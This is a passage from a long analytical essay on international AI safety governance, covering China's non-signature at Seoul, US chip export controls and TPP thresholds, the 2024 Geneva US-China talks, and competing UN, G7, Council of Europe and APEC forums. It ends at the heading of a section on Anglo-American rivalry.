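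China did not sign the Seoul ministerial statement. The UK government confirmed that Chinese officials, academics and companies attended in person and took part in the discussions, and MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) also reported that China attended the meetings but did not join the agreements. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada has stated that Chinese representatives signed the ministerial statement, but the official list of signatories does not include them. Brazil and Ireland, which endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, are also missing from the Seoul list, while Mexico and New Zealand are new signatories.

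One Chinese company, Zhipu (now Z.AI), was among the 16 that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the opening day of the Seoul summit. The UK government's announcement gave some emphasis to the signatories from China and the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to assess the risks of its models throughout their development and use, and to decide which severe risks it would consider intolerable. It also promised to publish a safety framework before the French summit explaining how it planned to keep risks below the level it considered intolerable. In the most extreme case, if it could not reduce the risks enough, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

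That is the strongest sentence anyone signed at either summit, and Zhipu, a Chinese company, signed it even though the Chinese government did not sign a much vaguer text. The commitments are voluntary, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* noted. Each company sets its own thresholds and may take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government. Zhipu could therefore consult Beijing, and OpenAI could consult Washington, without either company showing the other anything beyond a published document.

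China may have dropped out when commitments required sharing sensitive information with a rival, rather than simply as they became more concrete. Chinese signatures appear on texts that require no such sharing, even when the promises sound demanding. They are missing from the testing statement and the Statement of Intent, under which partners would learn about one another's models and tests. Concern about relative gains would produce this pattern, but so would an invitation list that kept China out of the meetings on testing. The Ministerial Statement, which China also did not sign, fits the pattern less well because very little in it involves sharing secrets.

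### Why China's name is missing

The best-documented reason concerns the second day at Bletchley. Dowden said openly that some sessions were for like-minded countries, and the testing statement provides for work with governments that have "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". China had the capabilities, but the participants were very unlikely to have described its interests as aligned with theirs.

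It is unclear whether Britain offered China the testing agreement. Digital Watch's *Agreement on testing new AI models between developers and governments* notes that the Chinese delegation "did not endorse" it, which could mean that China refused or that nobody asked. When Reuters asked China's science ministry why China had not agreed, the ministry declined to say and referred questions about the arrangements to the British. A British spokesperson would not discuss individual countries. When a journalist asked Sunak why he had excluded China from the final day, he did not answer directly and said he had achieved the outcome he wanted.

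Reuters also reported speculation that Britain wanted to present a united front, or that Wu was too junior to appear beside a vice president and heads of government. Rank could explain Wu's absence from the photograph but not China's absence from the agreement, since a government can endorse a text without sending anyone senior.

Rivalry is a more plausible explanation, but still an inference. Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Henshall that many in the US government hoped export controls would be enough to govern AI. Henshall writes that the United States preferred to keep advanced AI among allies and to coordinate through small groups such as the G7. If so, it had little reason to want China in a testing partnership. China had its own reasons to stay out, since the tests would cover national security and the United States, the partnership's most powerful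 member, had tightened its restrictions on selling chips to China just over two weeks earlier.

A preference for close partners would also explain why Switzerland and India were missing, which rivalry with China alone cannot explain. It is harder to tell how much of that preference was a response to China. The G7 countries were used to working together and had AI companies or safety researchers to contribute, so they might well have started with a small group even if China had been friendly.

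Neither the UK government's announcement nor the news reports explain why China did not sign the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Several obvious explanations are weak. The statement's references to human rights and shared values did not stop Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates from signing. Signatories did not need an AI safety institute, since the statement also allowed for "other relevant institutions" and countries such as Rwanda signed without one. The dangers it named are close to ones that China had already acknowledged at Bletchley.

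The thresholds are the most important addition to what China had already accepted. A government that expects its companies to catch up may be wary of helping to define which capabilities are too dangerous, especially if its rival's companies run most of the tests. Soviet leaders had a similar worry about the Baruch Plan. China may equally have objected to the forum, because it favoured the United Nations. Both explanations fit China's general position, but there is no direct evidence for either.

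### What became of the pledges

The partnership led to tests. Bhatti told MPs in May 2024 that the British institute had carried out its first tests of models before release. The British and American institutes were still working together in July 2026, when they tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, although China was not a partner. Not all ten countries have made such testing a condition of release.

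The ministers' thresholds fared worse. When governments met in Paris in February 2025, they had adopted no shared definition of a severe risk.

The company pledge had mixed results. More organisations joined, and the UK government added their names to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) just before the Paris summit. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had published frameworks by then. In September 2025 California enacted a law that requires the largest developers to publish one, which made part of the pledge a legal duty for companies under its jurisdiction. The promise not to release a dangerous model remains voluntary, and it matters most for companies that publish their weights. Z.AI published the weights of GLM 5.3, which researchers later used to break into Firefox. This does not prove that Z.AI breached the pledge, because companies set their own thresholds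 and decide whether a model has crossed them.

| Text | Who agreed to it | What they promised | Could an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including China and the United States | To cooperate on understanding frontier risks and to develop policies at home | Hardly, beyond whether governments met again |
| Safety-testing statement, 2 November 2023 | Ten countries, the EU and ten companies; not China | To develop government testing before and after release, and share results where appropriate | In part: institutes publish some results, but can keep others secret |
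| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent, 21 May 2024 | The same ten countries and the EU; not China | To support safety institutes and build a network between them | In part: whether institutes exist and meet is public, but what they share may not be |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU; not China, which attended | To work on shared thresholds for severe risks, with proposals before the Paris summit | Yes for the thresholds, which governments had not adopted by then |
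| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 21 May 2024 | 16 companies at first, including China's Zhipu | To publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot reduce enough | Yes for publication; mostly no for whether a company respects its own threshold |

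## Chip export controls and the Geneva talks

On 17 October 2023, about two weeks before the Bletchley summit, the United States tightened its rules on selling AI chips to China. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the US Commerce Department's concern about chips that could train "frontier AI models that have the most significant potential for advanced warfare applications". The Bletchley Declaration covered much the same models, so China was discussing the safety of frontier AI with a government that was trying to limit China's ability to build it.

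American officials wanted to keep chip export controls out of the safety talks, but Chinese officials raised them. The Americans complained about how China used AI, which was also their reason for the controls.

### What the United States restricted

Three weeks before the first rule, President Biden's national security adviser described a change of policy in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022). He said the United States had previously been content to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors in key technologies, but now needed "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. The new policy reflected a concern with relative gains, since any Chinese progress that narrowed the gap now counted as a loss, even if the remaining lead would once have been considered wide enough. Sullivan also thought export controls could weaken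 an adversary over time, and cited Russia's use of dishwasher chips in military equipment.

The October 2022 rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China, and officials would refuse most applications. It also restricted chipmaking equipment, goods for Chinese supercomputers, and help from Americans in making advanced chips in China. In the rule's text, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the bureau gave military and human rights reasons, writing that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military planning, and track its citizens. The bureau applied the rule to the whole country because China deliberately shares technology between its companies and its armed forces, which makes it hard to tell civilian buyers from military ones.

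The main measure of a chip's power was what the rules now call *total processing performance*, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Bit length is the size of the numbers a chip works with. Chips do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so multiplying operations per second by bit length makes the figures comparable. The threshold was a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) shows in a worked example that a chip reaches it with 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip at the time, performs 312 trillion at 16 bits, so its TPP is 4,992.

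The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it also exchanged data with other chips above a certain speed. Nvidia legally avoided the rule by designing chips for China with slower connections. American officials concluded that these chips could train AI models nearly as well.

The October 2023 rule therefore dropped the connection speed. In its place, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) introduced *performance density*, TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. CSET suggests that officials feared Chinese companies would buy weaker chips in larger numbers. Simply lowering the TPP threshold to 1,600 would also have caught gaming chips and discontinued models, so officials used density to pick out the more advanced designs. A data-centre chip now needed a full licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its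 TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92.

A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 that measures 300 square millimetres has a density of 6.7 and needs a full licence. At 500 square millimetres the density is 4, and the exporter only has to notify the government and wait up to 25 days for an answer. At 800 square millimetres the density is 2.5, and the exporter can ship the chip without a licence or notification.

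Officials also extended the controls to 43 more countries because they suspected that chips were reaching China through third parties. Chinese companies could no longer get around the rules by buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. But CSET pointed out at the time that they could still rent the same chips from cloud companies abroad, including American ones.

In December 2024 the United States extended its chip export controls to *high-bandwidth memory*, which feeds data to AI processors fast enough to keep them busy. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* cites an estimate that this memory makes up about half the cost of manufacturing an Nvidia AI chip. Two South Korean companies and one American company dominate the market, which makes the memory a good target for controls. The controls applied to memory with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second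 per square millimetre. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* (2025), American and allied companies could still sell memory below 3.3 on this measure without a licence, on certain conditions.

The package also covered 24 types of chipmaking equipment and added 140 companies and other organizations to a list of restricted buyers. Its stated aims were broader than in 2022. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), the United States wanted to slow China's development of advanced AI with military potential and hold back China's chip industry. Officials added that advanced models could make it easier to develop cyberweapons or biological weapons. Governments had named almost the same dangers at Bletchley, but here the United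 States cited them as a reason to keep the technology from China. WorldECR (2024), a trade publication, reported that China lodged "serious protests".

### From Woodside to Geneva

On 15 November 2023, Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. American and Chinese representatives had spent months preparing that commitment, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). Xi agreed to the talks even though the United States had planned to bring its new chip rule into force the day after the meeting.

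The two governments described the agreement differently. The White House said the talks were meant to address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety. *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), from China's official news agency, Xinhua, mentions only talks on AI, a vaguer wording that left more room to discuss chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a think tank, called the agreement a "modest deliverable" and noted that China's statement listed AI alongside subjects such as drug control.

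It took another six months to arrange a meeting. In April 2024 the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, agreed to hold one, and American officials then told reporters what it would exclude. *US, China to discuss AI risks* (Martina and Hunnicutt, 2024) quotes one unnamed official, who ruled out technical collaboration and joint frontier research and said that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation". A second official was a little more hopeful and wanted to explore whether there were rules that every country could accept.

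The Americans didn't expect to agree on anything specific. In Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024), a senior official compared the meeting to Cold War talks with the Soviet Union on avoiding nuclear war, and described it as groundwork for later rounds. The official also planned to complain about the Chinese military's use of AI, and said the United States had taken "targeted actions" in response. Those actions presumably included the chip controls, so the Americans planned to defend the reasons for the controls while refusing to discuss the controls themselves.

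### Two accounts of one meeting

The delegations met on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology and national security at the White House, led the American side with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. They brought officials from the Commerce Department, which ran both the chip controls and the new American AI safety institute. Yang Tao, the foreign ministry's head of North American and Oceanian affairs, led the Chinese side, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs' translation of the ministry's account. He brought officials from the ministries of science and industry, the state planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither side listed anyone from its defence ministry, although military AI was one of the main American complaints.

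The United States and China issued separate accounts of the talks. The White House published *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), and China's State Council published *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth, professional and constructive" |
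| Safety | AI must be safe, secure and trustworthy for countries to enjoy its benefits | AI should put people first and be beneficial, safe and fair |
| Global rules | Keep building a global consensus on safe AI | Create a global framework and standards, with the UN as the main channel |
| Complaint | "Misuse of AI, including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and repression" in AI |
| Next step | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the two presidents had agreed |

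The American and Chinese accounts of the talks are similar enough on safety that either government could have endorsed the other's statement. But China's account omits the American charge of misuse, and the American account omits China's objection to the export controls. These complaints were part of the same dispute, since Washington justified the controls by citing Chinese military and surveillance uses of AI, while Beijing saw them as an attempt to hold China back.

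The meaning of *misuse* had also changed. At Bletchley it mainly referred to criminals or terrorists using a model to build a weapon, which both governments could oppose. At Geneva the United States applied it to the Chinese government. The meeting had no depth by Downs and colleagues' measure, since neither side agreed to change anything. It did show that officials from both countries could spend a day discussing AI risks, and China-US Focus reported that both governments were satisfied to have had the discussion.

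### Why there was no second round

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted in September 2026 that the two governments had held no official AI dialogue since Geneva. Neither account of the Geneva meeting gave a date for another. The governments have not explained why they never arranged one while Biden was in office, so any explanation is partly guesswork.

Chip export controls are an obvious possible reason that no second meeting followed the Geneva talks. China complained about the controls in Geneva, the United States would not negotiate over them, and a second meeting would probably have gone the same way. But when China broke off talks in protest, it tended to do so openly. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan, whereas it made no such announcement about the AI talks.

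The US presidential election also made progress harder. Biden withdrew from the race in July 2024, and Donald Trump won in November. Chinese officials had little reason to settle difficult questions with an administration that would soon leave office. The Americans had promised no results from the talks, so they had little to build on either.

At Woodside, China also agreed to work with the United States against the trade in fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. By the time the two presidents met in Lima in November 2024, China had introduced new controls on 55 dangerous drugs and the chemicals used to make them, which the White House welcomed. On AI, by contrast, Biden and Xi took stock of their efforts and affirmed principles, such as the need to address the risks and to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The chip dispute evidently didn't stop China from cooperating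 on other issues. It may have done more damage to the AI talks because the export controls were about AI, but drug control was also a much easier subject. A government can add a chemical to a list of controlled substances and cite that as progress, and no equivalent list existed for AI in May 2024.

Sixteen days after the Lima meeting, the United States announced its controls on memory.

### Did the controls make agreement harder?

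In a November 2023 interview with Henshall, the analyst Bill Drexel described American policy as "something close to economic war on China, particularly on artificial intelligence". A government that believes its rival wants to keep it weak will naturally suspect that a proposed safety limit has the same purpose. The chip export controls also gave Chinese officials a grievance that they have kept raising at meetings about AI. When Xi called for global cooperation on AI in Shanghai in July 2026, he also criticised the "overstretching" of national security (Ng and Chan, 2026, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*).

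There is no evidence that China ever withheld a safety commitment because of the chip controls. It endorsed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks after the October 2023 export rule, and Xi agreed to the AI talks about two weeks after that. If the controls were enough to stop Beijing from cooperating, a refusal would have been most likely in those weeks. But both commitments were shallow and required China to give up almost nothing. A deep agreement would be a better test, but neither government proposed one.

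Drexel also reported that American diplomats were frustrated by what they saw as China's habit of using shared problems, such as climate change and space debris, as leverage in its wider dealings with the United States. If they are right, Beijing would have found some other grievance had there been no chip controls. The governance researcher Robert Trager was more optimistic and reminded Henshall that the United States and the Soviet Union had cooperated on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 while on very bad terms. However, that treaty mainly restrained other countries, whereas a limit on frontier AI would restrain the United States and China themselves.

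Some American arguments for talking to China may also have added to its suspicions. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, supported a new round of AI talks in 2026 because they would show the United States where China was heading. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Chu asking whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Chu was no longer in government, but she was speaking at a public event in San Francisco, and any Chinese official who read her remarks would have had good reason to say less at the next meeting.

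### A lead, and something to trade

Supporters can argue that the controls made safety easier to achieve, because a country with a comfortable lead has time to test its models carefully, as the race example showed. The controls probably slowed Chinese companies, since Moonshot expected to release its major models half as often if it lost all access to chips abroad. But the average gap was only seven months, and Kimi K3 later nearly closed it. Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls, and the United States did not commit to using its lead for safety.

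The controls might also have changed China's interests. Drexel suggested to Henshall that if Chinese leaders gave up hope of keeping pace, they might push for strict international safety rules to slow the Americans down. This is plausible, but China did not behave that way at Geneva, where by its own account it asked for a UN framework and an end to the restrictions. It has also kept building its own chips, which suggests that it still expected to catch up.

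A less familiar argument for the controls is that tight limits on chips could, in principle, make a government more relaxed about sharing what it knows about safety. Knowing how a rival builds its models is worth less to a country that lacks the chips to copy them. In the earlier testing example, the leader gained 11 − 6*w* from a deep agreement, where 6 was the value of what its rival learned and *w* was how much the leader minded. If controls halved that value to 3, the leader's gain at *w* = 2 would rise from −1 to 5, and it would now prefer the deep agreement to the declaration, which was worth 3.

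In practice, the United States tightened its controls and still refused any technical collaboration. One explanation is that the same fear of China led to both decisions. If *w* had risen to 4 while the value fell to 3, the leader would have returned to −1.

The remaining argument is that the controls gave Washington something to trade. It could, for example, have offered to allow sales of certain chips in return for Chinese safety testing. The Biden administration ruled this out before Geneva. The Trump administration also kept the subjects apart, at least officially. After Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart AI talks, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said "we did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting", according to Bloomberg Government's *Greer* (2026). But The Next Web's *Chip export controls were not a major topic in Beijing* reports that sales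 of Nvidia's H200 to China were cleared within days of the summit. There is no public evidence that China made any concession on AI safety in return.

The offer may also be losing its value. By Nvidia's published figures, the H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the threshold set in 2022. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese orders had been few because China was trying to develop its own chips. If Chinese companies won't buy the chips, a promise to sell them would gain little in return. CSET had expected the controls to push China towards home-made alternatives, and Chinese companies seem to have turned to these even where American chips were on offer.

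### Distillation, rented chips and China's own controls

By 2026 the dispute had spread from chips to AI models. On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" *distillation*, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, for example by teaching it to imitate an American model's answers to millions of questions. The developer gets some of the benefit of the computing that went into the stronger model without needing as many chips, which weakens the effect of the chip controls.

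Distillation is a common technique and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as standard practice in talks that July. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington regarded it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers considered it one factor among several. If the American official is right, restricting chips alone will not preserve much of a lead.

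The dispute also makes joint safety work more delicate, because testers question a model and study its answers, as a company trying to distil the model does on a far larger scale. A few thousand test questions would be a poor basis for copying a frontier model, but that may not do much to reassure an official who already suspects the other side.

On 16 October, China proposed its own controls, which would restrict exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, AI agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but could still serve foreign customers through websites and apps. Technology already public would be exempt. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters must register in advance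 until the final list takes effect.

China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that one aim of its controls was to prevent misuse. Because Beijing has now adopted controls with a justification close to the American one, it will find it harder to object to such controls on principle, though it can still complain that the American ones go too far. China also now has restrictions it can offer to lift, which might eventually make a bargain easier.

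The United States addressed the problem of rented chips in November 2026, three years after CSET described it. A new rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. On the same day, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should take part in major military decisions involving AI. As in 2023, a new American restriction did not stop China from making a promise that revealed none of its technology.

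## Competing forums for AI rules

On 18 October 2023, the day after the United States tightened its chip rules, Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum, a gathering of countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. Twelve days later the G7, seven rich democracies including the United States and Britain, published a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI.

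Each power promoted rules in forums where it had plenty of support. China could expect sympathy at the United Nations, where developing countries are a majority and each of the 193 members has one vote. The United States preferred to work with allies. The choice of forum affected the rules' content. The allies wrote mainly about dangerous models and democratic values, while the UN texts dealt mostly with poorer countries' access to AI.

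### China's initiative and the G7 code

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, names no country, but its complaints closely fit the United States. It opposes "exclusive groups" as well as "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the global AI supply chain. Chinese officials probably had the 2022 chip controls in mind, since the newer US rule was only a day old.

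As an alternative, China proposed that every country have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever its size or social system, and that the technology be available to the public on open-source terms. It also called for testing based on the level of risk, human control of AI, and caution by major countries in military uses. China supported talks at the UN on a new international institution to govern AI, and sent its proposals to the Secretary-General with the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (United Nations, 2023). Governments had nothing to sign, and the Initiative created no duties for any of them, including China.

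The G7 was more specific about frontier AI. Its *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists dangers that developers should test for, including help with biological or nuclear weapons, the discovery of software flaws, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Under the code, developers should test at several points before release and have independent outsiders do some of the testing. They should also share what they learn about dangerous capabilities with governments and other developers, as appropriate. The code is voluntary, though the G7 governments committed to propose ways of monitoring it.

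Any organisation may endorse the G7 code, so a Chinese company could have done so. But China had no say in drafting it, and developers who follow it should not build systems that "undermine democratic values". A company in a one-party state would find that an awkward promise to make. The G7 (2023) leaders also named democratic values among the principles they wanted to protect in their statement welcoming the code.

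The two texts differ most clearly on openness. Under the G7 code, developers should guard their model weights and limit access to unreleased ones, whereas China wanted to spread the technology. Each position suited its sponsors, since American companies had the best models and the most to lose from a leak, while Chinese companies could build on whatever others published. The two sides were closer on testing and human control, and they agreed on common wording at Bletchley two days after the code came out.

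### A treaty China could not simply join

The Council of Europe's treaty of September 2024 is the only binding text produced by the competing forums, and the hardest to join. Its member states, the EU and outside countries that had helped draft the treaty could sign it immediately (Council of Europe, 2024). Any other country, including China, must wait until the treaty is in force and then be invited with the unanimous consent of the parties, so a single party could keep China out.

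Parties to the treaty must assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Where appropriate, they must require testing before a system's first use. They must also set up independent oversight and report on their progress within two years. In the preamble, the signatories oppose using AI for repression, including "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance and censorship". China was not invited to take part, and would probably have objected to that wording if it had been.

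The treaty has large gaps in its coverage of frontier AI. It excludes national defence and lets parties exempt AI that protects their national security. It also generally excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, which covers most of the work of training a new model. Each party can decide whether to apply the treaty's rules to private companies or to take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* links the treaty's coverage of public and private actors to its origins in the Council of Europe. China did not take part in the negotiations, so it cannot have requested these exemptions.

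By late October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database listed 21 signatories to the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, but only the EU had ratified it. The treaty was not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU declared that it would apply the treaty to private companies through its AI Act, which it had adopted before the treaty opened for signature. This part of the treaty therefore has little depth for the EU by Downs and colleagues' measure.

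### Two resolutions at the United Nations

In 2024 the General Assembly adopted one resolution on AI led by the United States and another led by China. Neither is binding.

| | American-led, 21 March 2024 | Chinese-led, 1 July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development | Helping developing countries build AI capacity |
| Sponsors | 123 co-sponsors, including China | More than 140 sponsors |
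| Position of the other power | China co-sponsored it | The United States supported it |
| Adoption | Without a vote | By consensus |
| Military AI | Excluded | Excluded |
| Frontier AI | One passing mention of "advanced" systems | None |

The United States had consulted more than 120 countries on the text of its resolution. Introducing it, the US ambassador spoke of AI's existential challenges and said the world must "govern this technology rather than have it govern us", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. The resolution is much milder. The UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution A/78/L.49* (2024) encourages testing before release and calls on states to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law. The harms it names include discrimination, false information and accidents, but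 not biological weapons or loss of control, risks that the United States and China had both acknowledged at Bletchley less than five months before.

China's resolution is also milder than its Initiative. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) changes the Initiative's "equal rights" to develop AI to "equal opportunities", with respect for intellectual property. Governments note the risks of open-source AI as well as its benefits. They express concern about actions "inconsistent with international law" rather than about unilateral coercive measures, and the United States could say that this wording did not describe its chip controls. They support a central UN role in "international development cooperation", not in governing AI.

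It is unclear how many of these changes the Americans asked for. But ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its "positive role". Fu also said China had wanted to highlight the UN's central role in AI governance, so the final wording fell short of China's aims.

China kept a call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" in the resolution. On the day it was adopted without a vote, Fu criticised a US Treasury proposal to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing, saying such measures did not foster an inclusive business environment. The United States had supported the same wording without dropping the proposal. Both governments could defend the resolution at home because each could interpret it in its own way.

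### Why consensus was possible

Neither resolution required the United States or China to reveal anything about its models. Both encouraged technology transfer, but only "on mutually agreed terms", so an American company could refuse to share its technology. Both also left governments free to follow their own national priorities and excluded military AI, where a promise of restraint could have affected the balance of power. Even a government that cared a great deal about relative gains therefore had little to fear from its rival's resolution.

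Both powers wanted the support of developing countries, most of which wanted help with training, infrastructure and funding. An American vote against China's resolution could have looked like a vote against those countries. The UN resolutions fit Snidal's argument that relative gains matter less when many states are involved, but they are weak evidence for it because the United States and China gave up so little.

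Fu told reporters that military AI was also very important, and that China broadly supported other countries' initiative for a separate resolution on it. Leaving it out of the 2024 texts therefore did not mean that China refused to discuss it anywhere. It may have been easier to pass a resolution about development first.

### From UN bodies to a new Chinese organisation

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up two forums of its own. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together to discuss it. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh et al., 2025) treats both as part of a wider UN effort that includes the 2024 Global Digital Compact. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can make binding rules or order a company to submit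 a model for testing.

A month later Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told the Security Council that the United States opposed all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. This was a clear change from March 2024, when American diplomats had worked to build a global consensus on AI safety. Rivalry with China was one reason, since the administration had promised in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. But in the same plan it also criticised burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and the G7 was among the bodies it named. Because the administration disliked such rules in general, it might have opposed a strong UN role even without the rivalry.

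In July 2025 China proposed a new institution, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, and suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. GDN Online reported that Xi promoted the idea again that autumn in South Korea, at a summit of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum. The proposal fitted China's earlier demand for a larger voice for developing countries, but it was harder to reconcile with China's view that the UN should be the main channel, because a new organisation could compete with the UN for governments' time.

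APEC works by consensus, and its 21 members include the United States, China, Japan and Russia, but not Britain, India or the EU. APEC leaders adopted an AI initiative for 2026–2030 at the South Korean summit, less than six weeks after Kratsios's speech. The initiative presents AI mainly as a source of innovation, productivity and growth. The United States had rejected central control of AI, but it could still accept voluntary cooperation in an economic forum where it had a veto.

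China hosted APEC in 2026 and used the year to promote AI cooperation. In July, participants at a forum in Chengdu issued a statement with four priorities, including secure development (APEC, 2026). By October, according to sources cited in The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026), the United States and China were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen while also competing to set the agenda.

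On 17 November Chen Xu, the Chinese official who chaired APEC's preparatory talks, announced an "important consensus" on AI. AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026) reports that members had discussed safe deployment, responsible use and, for the first time, the role of data in AI's growth. Stan's *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China's Chen Xu says* (2026) notes that Chen gave no details of the consensus. APEC leaders adopted their Shenzhen Outlook on 19 November, according to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026). Chen described talks about how people deploy and use AI, which is an easier subject for rivals than what their developers may build.

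### Do several forums help or hinder?

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who work in Beijing and Cambridge, led a report for the World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation. They and their colleagues see global AI governance as increasingly fragmented and want a framework centred on the UN. They blame the fragmentation on differences in countries' development and priorities, a "zero-sum game mindset", and export controls. Their proposal is close to China's own position, which may make the US less likely to accept it. Their concern is still reasonable, because AI risks cross borders and a country can't protect itself fully through its own laws.

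Having several forums also duplicates work. The Bletchley summit led to an international scientific report on AI, and the UN General Assembly later created a separate panel. Both need experts to review much of the same research. A small country may not have enough specialists to follow the UN, a regional organisation and a series of summits. Large countries benefit because they can take an issue to whichever forum is likely to produce the outcome they want.

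Dividing subjects among the forums is probably more damaging than duplicating them. China was absent from the allies' discussions about testing frontier models, and the UN resolutions barely covered such models. If every forum had covered the same dangers, China's absence from some forums would have mattered less.

A single forum for all countries would not necessarily have produced stronger rules. The UN resolutions had the widest support and were among the least demanding texts. The G7 could describe specific dangers, and the Council of Europe could include reporting and oversight, because neither needed China's agreement. But if the United States had insisted on settling everything with allies, it would have had fewer forums for reaching agreement with China.

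Ideas can also move between forums. The G7's concerns about biological weapons and cyberattacks also appear in the Bletchley Declaration, which China endorsed. Governments were drafting the G7 text and the declaration at about the same time, so the overlap does not prove that one shaped the other. But it shows that China could accept these concerns in a text without the G7's name or its language about democratic values.

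Having several forums probably did little harm in 2023 and 2024, because neither power was offering a deep agreement that a single forum could have adopted. It would do more harm to something like a common system for reporting AI accidents. If the United States and its allies reported to one body and China to another, each side could miss warnings it needed.

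## The contest between Britain and the United States to lead

Britain and the United States belonged to the same allied forums, but each wanted other countries to follow its lead on AI safety. In the autumn of 2023 they announced similar AI safety institutes within a week of each other. They then divided the work, and for a while the contest seemed to have done little harm beyond hurting British pride. It became more serious in September 2026, when the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from British testers.

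### Britain's bid

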